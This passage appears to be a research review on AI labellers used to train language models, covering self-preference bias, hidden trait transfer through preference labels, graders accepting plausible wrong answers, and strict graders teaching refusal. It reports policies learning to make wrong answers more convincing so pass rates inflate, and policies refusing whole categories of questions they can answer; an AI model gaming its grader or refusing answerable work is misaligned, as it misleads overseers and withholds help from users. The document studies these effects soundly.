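Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without retraining it. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried steering the labeller, Llama 3.1 8B, as it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three uninvolved models set the gold labels by majority vote. The researchers averaged the labeller's activations over its unbiased choices and subtracted the average over its biased ones. They added a multiple of this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the labeller judged. They also tried finding a vector by optimisation, and compared both vectors with fine-tuning the labeller by DPO. The table gives the share of choices that each method reversed. In the tests of the two vectors, the labeller was not told which model had written which summary.

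| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from averaged activations | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Vector from optimisation | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning by DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal method would reverse all the choices in the first column and none in the others. A prompt that warned the labeller about self-preference corrected none of the unjustified choices. The averaged vector reversed nearly as many justified choices as unjustified ones, so it mostly pushed the labeller towards GPT-3.5's summaries. Fine-tuning corrected only half of the unjustified choices but reversed far fewer correct ones than the vector did, which makes it the most promising of the three for labelling training data.

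Yang and colleagues changed the verdict format so that labellers chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the winner. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, with a 70% reduction for LongCat. Asking labellers for an explanation first sometimes raised the bias slightly, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The tasks may explain the difference, because reasoning can uncover an error in a mathematics solution, but there may be no error to find when two answers are equally good.

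Li and colleagues tested five corrections for preference leakage on pairs of answers that people had labelled. One answer in each pair came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model than the unrelated one. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced this gap from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Having GPT-4 reason before judging reduced it to 15.6, while a warning prompt and paraphrasing each increased it slightly.

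### When every answer comes from the policy

Saito and colleagues argued in 2023 that self-preference matters little in AI feedback, because the labeller always compares answers from the same model. The argument holds if self-preference is a fixed bonus for authorship, because the bonus cancels out when every answer receives it.

The bonus does not cancel if it depends on how closely an answer resembles the labeller's own writing. Answers from one policy vary in tone and layout, so some will be closer to the labeller's style than others. Training can then amplify even a slight preference, as in the earlier length example. If the labeller picks the more familiar of two equally good answers 55% of the time, training to the optimum with the same β of 0.1 raises the share of the time the policy writes the familiar one from 50% to 88%.

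Li and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence that such tastes pass through labels alone. They first trained the students on text written by people, then used DPO on preferences from GPT-4o or Gemini. The students never imitated the labellers' answers, yet the leakage score averaged 5.2% (7.7% on one test set and 2.7% on the other). This is much less than the 23.6% from copying answers. The result comes from a single round of DPO, so it doesn't show how far a policy would drift towards its labeller's style in a long training run.

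A developer who uses the same labeller to train a policy and to measure its progress can mistake this drift for improvement. Checking the policy's win rates with a second labeller from another model family would reveal part of the problem, but not the biases that both labellers share.

Saito and colleagues' premise also fails when the candidates come from several models. Self-preference matters most directly in this case, because the bonus for authorship no longer cancels out. UltraFeedback, which supplied Li and colleagues' prompts, contains answers by various models, including WizardLM and Falcon. A labeller that favours one source will choose its answers too often across all prompts. A reward model or DPO can then learn the features that mark that source, and the classifier's 82% accuracy shows that such features are easy to find. Developers can avoid much of this bias by comparing only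 answers from the same source, or by choosing a labeller unrelated to all of them.

Some systems compare each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from another model, as NVIDIA did with Gemma 4 for Nemotron 3.5. A labeller biased against Gemma's style would raise the scores of all the policy's answers to a prompt by a similar amount. Most of that error would cancel when those answers are compared with each other, but any bias towards some of the policy's own styles over others would remain.

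When the policy grades itself, as in DeepSeek-V4, every answer comes from the same model, but the grader may well favour the policy's usual mistake over an occasional right answer. Chen and colleagues' result suggests this, although they compared answers from different models. A labeller from another developer is only a partial safeguard, since labellers in research reported by The Decoder tended to favour models that make errors similar to their own.

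### Traits passed through preference labels

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model could acquire another model's liking for an animal by training on number sequences the other model had written. They called this subliminal learning because the sequences contained no reference to the animal. The first model learned to imitate the biased model's text, whereas a policy trained on AI feedback writes its own text and receives only the labelling model's verdicts, which carry far less information.

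Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether verdicts are enough. The policy and the labeller were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The policy, which had no special instructions, wrote five continuations for each of many lists of numbers. The labeller's system prompt told it that it loved cats, lions or pandas. For each continuation, the researchers calculated

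score = log-probability under the animal-loving prompt − log-probability under a neutral prompt

The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. The researchers then used DPO to train one policy on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. They trained a control policy on labels from a labeller given only a neutral prompt. If the labels pass on the preference, the first policy should show a stronger preference for the animal than the control does, and the policy trained on reversed labels should show a weaker one.

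The researchers then asked the policies 50 differently worded questions about their favourite animal. The table shows the share of questions on which the first policy in each comparison gave the target animal a higher probability than the second did.

| Comparison | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal labels against control | 80% | 96% | 44% |
| Reversed labels against control | 2% | 4% | 28% |
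| Normal against reversed labels | 82% | 96% | 52% |

The pattern is clear for cats and lions, and the reversed labels make the training procedure itself an unlikely cause. For pandas, there was almost no separation. A second round of training weakened the effect under DPO. It strengthened the effect only when the policy imitated the preferred answers instead.

The labelling rule in this experiment was unusually good at passing on the trait, because subtracting the neutral score removes almost everything the labeller would normally respond to and leaves the effect of loving the animal. Magistrali and colleagues also tried something closer to an ordinary comparison, asking the labeller which of two number lists better reflected its "inner preferences". When the labeller was given the animal only in its prompt, the normally trained policy beat the reversed one on 0% of questions for cats, 12%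 for lions and 34% for pandas, the opposite of what transmission would produce. When the labeller had also been fine-tuned to have the preference, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%. The evidence that ordinary verdicts transmit the trait is therefore weak and inconsistent.

### Traits passed through reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B policies, which wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers. Each list's reward was its log-probability under the labeller, with no neutral score subtracted. The labeller was the policy's own starting model, given a love of one animal by a system prompt or by fine-tuning. Lists that contained either animal's name received the lowest reward in their group.

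Each run had a paired run with the same starting weights and prompts but a labeller that favoured a different animal. Comparing the two runs removes changes that both labellers would cause, such as learning the list format. The measure of transfer was half the difference between the two runs' shifts in preference for one animal's name over the other's.

Kim and Choi tested every combination of two policies, two ways of creating the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which gave 48 settings. They excluded two settings because the starting policy broke the list rules too often. In 17 of the remaining 46, the policy moved towards its labeller's animal by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple tests. Six of those 17 settings used lists containing only numbers.

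The shifts were small. A transfer of 0.035 means that the relative probability of the two animal names differs by about 7% between the twins. The largest significant transfer, 0.082, corresponds to about 18%. The researchers sampled answers in 12 settings. The choice of animal shifted in two of them, but neither shift remains significant after correction.

Kim and Choi tested whether the labeller's animal caused the transfer. In two of the settings, they scored every list with both labellers and rewarded both twins with the average, which removed only the difference between the labellers. The policies changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared.

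The researchers explain the effect with an approximation for one training step:

change in preference ≈ learning rate × sum of (adjusted reward × k)

The sum runs over all the lists in the step. For each list, k measures how much its probability rises when the policy's preference shifts towards the animal. Rewarding a list with positive k also strengthens that preference. The trait passes on only if the labeller's own preference for the animal leads it to give higher rewards to lists with positive k than to lists with negative k.

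The traces in the lists were simple. Labellers scored invented words higher when the words shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, mentioning an animal made the labeller favour larger or smaller values. Most of these number preferences remained when "You love" in the prompt was changed to "You hate", so much of the signal came from the animal's name, whatever the attitude towards it. When the researchers retrained six settings with different wording, transfer occurred in five with "love", three with "hate" and two with a neutral mention.

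The effect also depended on a close match between labeller and policy. When the labeller came from the other model family, no setting met the criterion for transfer. None of the 16 combinations with larger labellers of 8 billion parameters met it either, even when the labeller came from the policy's own family. These labellers still scored lists differently depending on their animal, but they favoured different lists, and rewarding those lists didn't move the policy's preference in a consistent direction.

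The case most relevant to current training is a labeller that shares the policy's base model but has a different prompt or extra fine-tuning. Even there, Kim and Choi's reward differs from normal practice, since it measures the probability the labeller assigns to the text rather than the labeller's rating of its quality. Both experiments also used small models. They show that hidden transmission is possible, but not how often it happens with ordinary quality scores.

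### A labeller's character

Kim and Choi also gave labellers traits that a developer might care about more than a favourite animal. One labeller's prompt said that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and its twin's prompt said that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers, but the labellers' character showed in the scores in all 12 settings. From list to list, the difference in scores between two labellers with opposite characters varied 16% to 90% more than the difference between two labellers with the same character described in different words.

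The effect on the policies was less predictable. Seven of the 12 settings showed significant transfer at some point during training, and six showed it at the end. Of those six, four had moved towards the labeller's character and two away from it. The clearest case was a Qwen policy whose description of its own manner became harsher than its twin's. But the choices implied by the policies' answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point.

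A developer who gives a labeller a persona can't assume that the policy will move towards that persona, or that the persona won't affect unrelated tasks. Kim and Choi suggest scoring the policy's own outputs under the persona and its opposite before training, and checking whether the differences favour outputs that would shift the policy. Of their 12 settings, the three with the weakest match between scores and policy showed no transfer. In the other nine, the policy first moved in the direction the check had indicated, though in two it later reversed.

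## Accepting wrong answers that look right

A labeller often has to judge whether an answer is correct without seeing a correct one, which is called reference-free judging. It must then solve the problem itself or find a flaw in the answer. If it can do neither, it can only judge by surface features such as orderly steps, a confident tone and the right vocabulary. Its verdict then measures plausibility, and training on it rewards the policy for producing plausible answers.

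*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that looks up passages before it answers. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its three passages did not settle the question, though one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A labeller that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but the same labeller caught the error once it could read the passages. Using a stronger labeller helps little when the source documents are missing. On one test set, the best of three labellers without the documents had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, while the worst with them reached 0.775. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

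*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 labellers that gave numerical ratings to one response at a time. It found that scores bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses seem strong in isolation. Under GRPO, the small differences between these scores can still cause large updates.

### Questions the labeller cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a labeller can judge answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with model answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and six language models answered all 200. Three people marked each of the 1,200 responses, counting a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the markers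 reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as labellers. In the paired test, each labeller saw one correct and one incorrect response to a question, in both orders, and had to pick the correct one. It worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with an answer written by a person. The researchers measured agreement with the human markers by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

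kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table splits the results by whether the labeller had answered the question correctly itself.

| Labeller | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
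| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Giving GPT-4o a correct reference answer raised its agreement on questions it got wrong from 0.30 to 0.83. This suggests that most of the shortfall came from not knowing the answer, even though such questions are usually harder and their responses may be harder to judge for other reasons too.

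The labels are therefore worst on the questions where the policy has most to learn, at least when the policy grades itself or the labeller has similar knowledge. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and on the rest its verdicts would have given a policy little information about which answers were right.

### Questions the labeller can answer

A labeller can accept a wrong answer to a problem it knows how to solve. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an elementary mathematics problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately but misjudged after reading other models' wrong answers. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step and to 3 when it had a reference answer.

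In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) examined what happens when a policy trains on such verdicts. The main experiment used the small open model Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. The same model graded them without a reference answer, and DPO trained the policy to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones. Zhou ran two rounds with each of three random seeds.

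A program measured true accuracy by comparing the policy's final number with the dataset's answer on 1,319 test problems. Neither the policy nor the labeller saw the dataset's answers, and the comparison did not affect the reward. If the labeller's pass rate rises while the share of exact matches stays the same, the labeller must be accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones.

Zhou also deliberately kept the policy's true accuracy low, at about 20%, by making it reply in a fixed data format with its reasoning mode switched off. The labeller therefore had many wrong answers to misjudge.

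Over the two rounds, the share of answers the labeller marked correct rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were actually correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

### How large the gap can become

The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the labeller accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. The answers that pass are the right ones it does not reject plus the wrong ones it accepts:

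pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-rejection rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-acceptance rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap between the labeller's score and the truth:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-acceptance rate − accuracy × false-rejection rate

Before training, 20.9% of answers were right, but the labeller passed 71.6%, a gap of about 50.7 percentage points. This matches the labeller's error rates, since it accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of right ones (0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.507). In the most conservative of the three training runs, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to 90.6%, which gives a gap of about 72 points. The gap averaged 73.5 points over the three runs.

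The false-acceptance rate cannot exceed 1 and the false-rejection rate cannot fall below 0, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. This ceiling holds for any labeller and is calculated here from accuracy before training. In the main experiment, two short rounds of training brought the gap to more than nine-tenths of the ceiling. The table compares this result with three of Zhou's other settings.

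| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus problems, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions from TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

With reasoning allowed on the grade-school problems, the gaps were between 0.086 and 0.125. The negative gap on TruthfulQA means that the labeller passed fewer answers than were right. These controls show that a policy that is usually right has little room to inflate its score. They don't show that the labeller had become reliable, since in the third setting it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The gap there was small only because there were few wrong answers to accept, and it could widen again if a developer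 used the same policy and labeller on harder problems.

Low accuracy can also arise without any suppression. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs for recent coding problems with its reasoning switched on, about 30% of them passed the hidden tests. Before any training on the model's own verdicts, those verdicts overestimated the pass rate by 27.5 percentage points.

Zhou ran two further checks on the cause of the inflation. The first used the starting model, kept unchanged, as the labeller on a subset of 128 test problems. It accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. Because the labeller hadn't changed, the rise means the policy's errors had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were also shorter on average after training, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the rise. In the second check, Zhou replaced the labeller's verdict with the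 exact-match result and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap barely moved, so the inflation came from the labeller's reward, not from DPO.

Outcomes vary even when accuracy is low. When Gemma 3 12B was both policy and labeller and accuracy was about 24%, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Requiring approval from labellers in three model families did not close the gap in the Qwen experiment.

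### Committing to an answer first

Zhou found that the labeller still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers even after being told to solve each problem itself before giving a verdict, and to reject the answer if it was unsure. The labeller could see the policy's answer while it worked, and its own calculation tended to reach the same number.

The false-acceptance rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012 when the labeller had to write down its own final answer, in machine-readable form, before comparing it with the policy's. It could accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The policy's answer was still visible in the prompt throughout. The labeller's own answer was right 97% of the time. A Llama 3.1 8B labeller improved similarly, with a false-acceptance rate of 0.035 when it wrote its own answer first.

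Zhou attributes the improvement to committing to an answer. But the comparison also replaces the labeller's overall impression with an exact match as the rule for accepting an answer, and some of the improvement may come from that stricter rule.

A simple bound explains why the method can work. Suppose that the labeller reaches its answer independently of the policy's. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

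false-acceptance rate ≤ 1 − labeller's solving accuracy

Solving accuracy here means accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong, which may be harder than average. Zhou's labeller solved 93% of problems when it could not see the policy's answer, so its false-acceptance rate should be at most 0.07. The observed rate of 0.012 is lower because the labeller and the policy often reach different wrong answers to the same word problem. The earlier prompt's rate of 0.719 is about ten times the 0.07 limit, so the labeller's supposedly independent solution must have depended on the answer it was checking.

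Zhou then used the stricter form of the method as the training reward, so the labeller never saw the policy's answer. Across three runs of two rounds each, the labeller accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With the ordinary reward, the false acceptance rate on the same test questions rose from 0.65 to 0.89. In the Gemma experiment, a Qwen3-4B labeller that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer had a false acceptance rate near 0.005 in all three runs. That labeller could write up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning on, compared with 256 for the ordinary verdicts, so the difference is partly due to extra computation.

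Committing first stopped the score from rising falsely, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same under the new reward in this short training run.

The method works only for tasks with a single final answer that a program can match. It can't be used for essays, advice, summaries or most conversation, where two good responses may have hardly a sentence in common. Nor can it be used for proofs, because a labeller's own valid proof may take a different route. For such tasks, Zhou suggests that the labeller could commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests instead, but has not tried this. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) divides tasks in a similar way. When a program can check answers, it rewards agreement with a reference that the system itself produces. Otherwise, it rewards the share of rubric criteria that a labeller marks as met.

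### When the labeller's own answer is wrong

The bound gives little protection if the labeller usually fails at the task. In a coding experiment, Zhou measured the gap on the programs each labeller chose from 16 per problem. Committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8B labeller, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7B labeller, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

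Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same weakness in a much stronger labeller, Claude Opus 4.8. Each run had 12 rounds, and in each round Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight small Python programs. After each round, a search program kept the two best programs and used them to start the next round. Half of a program's score came from tests available to the search program and half from the labeller. Gozel counted how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed separate hidden tests.

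One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals of numbers. Under ordinary judging, the labeller gave high scores to 90 wrong programs in one run and 93 in the other. The winning program wrongly merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. The labeller found the line responsible, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. When the labeller had to commit to its own solution first, no wrong programs got high scores in either run.

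On a task that involved reading durations from text, the same change made things worse, raising the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the labeller's own program accepted malformed durations. In one run, the search in effect reproduced this mistake. It settled on programs whose scores averaged 0.99 but which passed 0.667 of the hidden tests, the same share as the labeller's solution.

Gozel suggests that developers run a quick check before using the method, by having the labeller solve a sample of the tasks and grading its solutions with tests it has not seen. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts and never solved the duration task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times, and under ordinary judging it gave high scores to only 4 wrong programs out of 96. A developer therefore can't assume that the more capable model is the better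 labeller for a given task. Opus's low success rate also suggests that the perfect result on the interval task was partly luck, since the labeller committed to one solution per run and a different attempt might have been wrong.

The experiment covers four small tasks, two of which showed no effect because the generator solved them from the start. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Still, the result fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's agreement with experts fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when its own wrong answers were used as references.

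### Giving the labeller a reference answer

A reference answer supplies knowledge that the labeller lacks, so it can help even when the labeller could not have solved the problem. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) measured the difference a reference answer makes on calculations about perovskite solar cells. The table's figures are percentages.

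| Labeller | Agreement with the truth, with reference | Agreement, without | Wrong answers accepted, with reference | Wrong answers accepted, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.4 | 84.9 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.4 | 55.2 | 10.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0 | 49.2 | 17.0 | 58.0 |

Without references, Claude passed 23.0% of the answers, close to the roughly 20% that were right, despite giving many wrong verdicts. It rejected 31% of the right answers but passed enough wrong ones that the two kinds of error nearly cancelled in the gap formula. A pass rate close to the true accuracy is therefore weak evidence that individual labels are correct. The Qwen results show that a labeller can make mistakes even when it only has to compare an answer with the reference.

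The reference must be correct. Krumdick and colleagues edited the human answers to contain errors and used them as references for questions that GPT-4o could answer. The five labellers' average agreement was 0.69 when they were given the original references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the faulty ones. It was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o had written and people had verified, so having people check a model's answers may be enough. Skipping that check is risky, because 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

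References can also help on some tasks where no program can check the answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to write reference responses to 60,000 general prompts for about $40. They trained two small models to imitate these responses. They then had each model write five new responses per prompt and compare them in pairs, and used DPO to train it on the best and the worst. Llama 3 8B scored 73.1 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval after training in which it saw the reference while comparing responses, and 67.5 after training without it. Qwen2.5 7B scored 70.0 with the reference and 65.1 without it. The benefit was large for coding and mathematics, and smaller for creative tasks with the Qwen model.

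Language models also judged these benchmarks, so the scores don't directly show how many more answers were correct. Part of the gain may come from responses that resemble DeepSeek-V3's in style. In separate tests of the labelling prompt, 11 labellers averaged 79.1% accuracy when it explicitly told them how to use the reference, compared with 74.0% and 74.8% for two earlier prompts that included a reference but gave less guidance.

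Kumar and colleagues found that a correct reference could reduce precision, the share of the errors a labeller flags that are real, when the labeller checked news summaries. Giving the labeller the original article improved precision, but adding a reference removed 82% of that improvement. A good summary can select different facts from the reference, and the labeller may have treated those differences as errors. Shi and colleagues asked which of two responses was better, a question that allows more legitimate differences than a search for errors does.

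## Rejecting correct answers of one kind

A labeller that accepts wrong answers inflates the policy's score, while one that rejects right answers may stop the policy from giving them even though it retains the knowledge to do so. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied both errors across 814 training runs. When a labeller rejected right answers to a few training questions of one kind, the policy could stop answering almost all questions of that kind. The labeller's errors about individual answers hardly spread to new questions.

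### Training a model to answer or abstain

The policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the labeller accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". If the labeller accepts an answer with probability q, the expected reward for giving it is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when q is above 0.5. But q is the chance that the labeller accepts the answer, not the chance that it is correct. If the labeller always rejects a particular correct answer, "I don't know" gets a higher reward, however confident the policy is in that answer.

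Yue and Vance trained with GRPO and sampled eight replies to each question. Suppose seven replies name Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire and one says "I don't know". If the labeller rejects Rome, the adjusted reward is −0.38 for each Rome reply and +2.65 for "I don't know". If it accepts Rome, the signs reverse. When all eight replies name Rome, their rewards are equal and the group gives no training signal, so rejecting Rome affects training only once the policy sometimes abstains on that question.

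Each run lasted 120 steps and used 750 training questions from one public dataset (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open). The test set had about 750 other questions. The main labellers were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Without a reference answer, they estimated the probability that the policy's answer was correct.

With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the labeller Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. To teach the policies to abstain, the researchers raised the threshold until each labeller accepted only 50% or 35% of the answers.

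A labeller this strict has to reject many right answers. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the labeller accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. Llama's PopQA answers were right 83% of the time, so accepting 35% means rejecting at least 58% of the right answers. The labeller rejects the ones it scores below its threshold. Three of the labellers needed thresholds between 0.97 and 0.998 to be this strict, so they rejected answers that they scored as probably correct. For example, the Qwen labeller rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

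### Single answers and kinds of question

The labeller is not involved when the trained policy answers a new question. Its verdicts from training can affect the new answer only through something that the new question or answer has in common with the old ones.

To test this, Yue and Vance built an artificial labeller that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. It selected them using a hash, a calculation that in effect assigns a random but fixed number to each piece of text. After training, the labeller accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised the rewarded answer to each training question and learned nothing that applied to new ones.

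The next table compares several kinds of labeller error by transfer, which is an error's effect on new questions divided by its effect on training questions.

| Error | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers chosen by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejecting right answers on a random half of the questions of every type | 0.04 |
| Accepting wrong answers that other labellers reject | 0.09 |
| A strict labeller's own rejections of right answers | 0.17 to 0.27 |
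| Accepting wrong answers if they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejecting right answers to certain types of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

Labelling errors spread when the policy can predict them from the question or the form of its answer. A strict labeller's rejections are only partly predictable, because they only partly follow the type of question.

Correct verdicts about single answers hardly carried over to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared trained policies with the untrained model, which answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least. Both abstained on the same share of questions. On a scale where a right answer earns 100 and an abstention 50, policies trained with the answer key scored on average 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained with the much stronger labeller Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.3 points above it, which could be chance. Training on the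 graders' knowledge corrected about one answer per hundred new questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, reached a similar conclusion about which questions models abstain on. They tested three models on three question sets. When the models learned to abstain through reinforcement learning, an average of 84.3% of their abstentions fell on questions the starting model would have got wrong. The average was 84.6% when abstentions were instead based on the agreement among each untrained model's samples. But training also improved the answers, with a net gain of about five right answers per hundred answered. Yue and Vance used a KL penalty that kept their policies close to the untrained model, which may explain part of the difference.

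### The capitals of former states

Seventeen of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the Qwen labeller at its strictest setting rejected eleven of those answers.

The researchers then tested Llama on 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known and 1% of the present-day ones. With the other three labellers in this test, it gave that answer for 89% to 94% of the former-state capitals. The Qwen policy did so for 53% to 82%.

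The policy could still name most of these capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" during generation, Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer. Training had mostly changed whether it answered, though the same policies lost a little accuracy across all new questions.

The policies also treated the two kinds of state more differently than their labellers did. When Llama named the right capital, the strict OLMo labeller rejected the answer 84% of the time for former states and 46% of the time for present-day ones. After training with this labeller, Llama refused to name 89% of the former-state capitals it could name before, and 5% of the present-day ones. It even refused to name 62% of the former-state capitals that this labeller would have accepted.

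The reward explains the direction of this change. If the policy can recognise the category but can't tell which answers in it the labeller would accept, its best choice is to answer every question if the labeller accepts more than half of the answers, and to refuse every question if it accepts fewer. This explanation is incomplete, since Yue and Vance found that a rule based on expected reward alone did not predict how the effects would differ between labellers.

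The loss extended beyond former states to questions of the form "In what country is X?", which also drew many rejections in training. On 2,569 fresh PopQA questions, Llama policies trained by strict labellers refused 83% of the country questions that Llama had reliably answered before training. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

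### Changing twelve verdicts

To show that the twelve training answers caused the loss, Yue and Vance replaced the labeller with a fixed list of verdicts. They copied the strict Mistral labeller's rejections, except that they set the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers by hand. Each figure is the mean of two runs.

| Rejected out of 12 | Former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
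|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Llama refused 9% and 54% in the two runs with no rejections among the twelve, so the baseline is uncertain. General strictness already makes Llama give up some of these capitals.

The contrast was clearer with a more lenient list, which copied the Qwen labeller's rejections at the setting where the labeller accepts as many answers as the answer key does. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals with all twelve former-state answers accepted (0%, 1% and 13% in the three runs), and 90% with all twelve rejected (79%, 93% and 100%).

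Further controls separated the effect of a labeller's strictness from the effect of which questions it rejects. One group of policies trained with the answer key plus random rejections, at rates that made them abstain about as often as policies trained with strict labellers. In this group, the Llama policy refused 50% of the former-state capitals and the Qwen policy 19%. Strictness alone therefore explains a substantial part of the loss at the strictest setting, especially for Llama. At the lenient setting, the Llama policy lost only 4% to 5% of these capitals with random rejections, but 42% with the Qwen labeller and 38% with the Mistral labeller. It lost only 3% with the Gemma labeller and 7% with the OLMo labeller, so a developer can't assume that all labellers have the same blind spot at a given strictness.

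Another control rejected as many correct answers as the Mistral labeller did, but chose the questions by a hash. Llama trained with this control refused 95% of questions about capitals of former states and 60% of those about present-day capitals, so it abstained widely without separating the two kinds. A third control rejected answers to whole types of question, but none to questions about capitals. Policies trained with it abstained on 66% to 72% of test questions, but refused at most 2% of those about capitals of former states. A policy stops answering a category of question when the labeller rejects the training answers in that category but accepts those to neighbouring questions.

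### What accuracy and abstention rates miss

The table gives results for Llama on new PopQA questions. True reward is the training reward recalculated with correct verdicts and multiplied by 100. The last column comes from the separate test on capitals.

| Source of the training reward | Abstentions | Wrong answers | True reward | Former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 10% | 11% | 83.7 | 2% |
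| Qwen labeller, threshold 0.5 | 1% | 18% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen labeller, accepting as many answers as the key | 26% | 6% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen labeller, accepting 35% | 61% | under 1% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Agreement with Llama's own samples | 20% | 7% | 82.9 | 11% |

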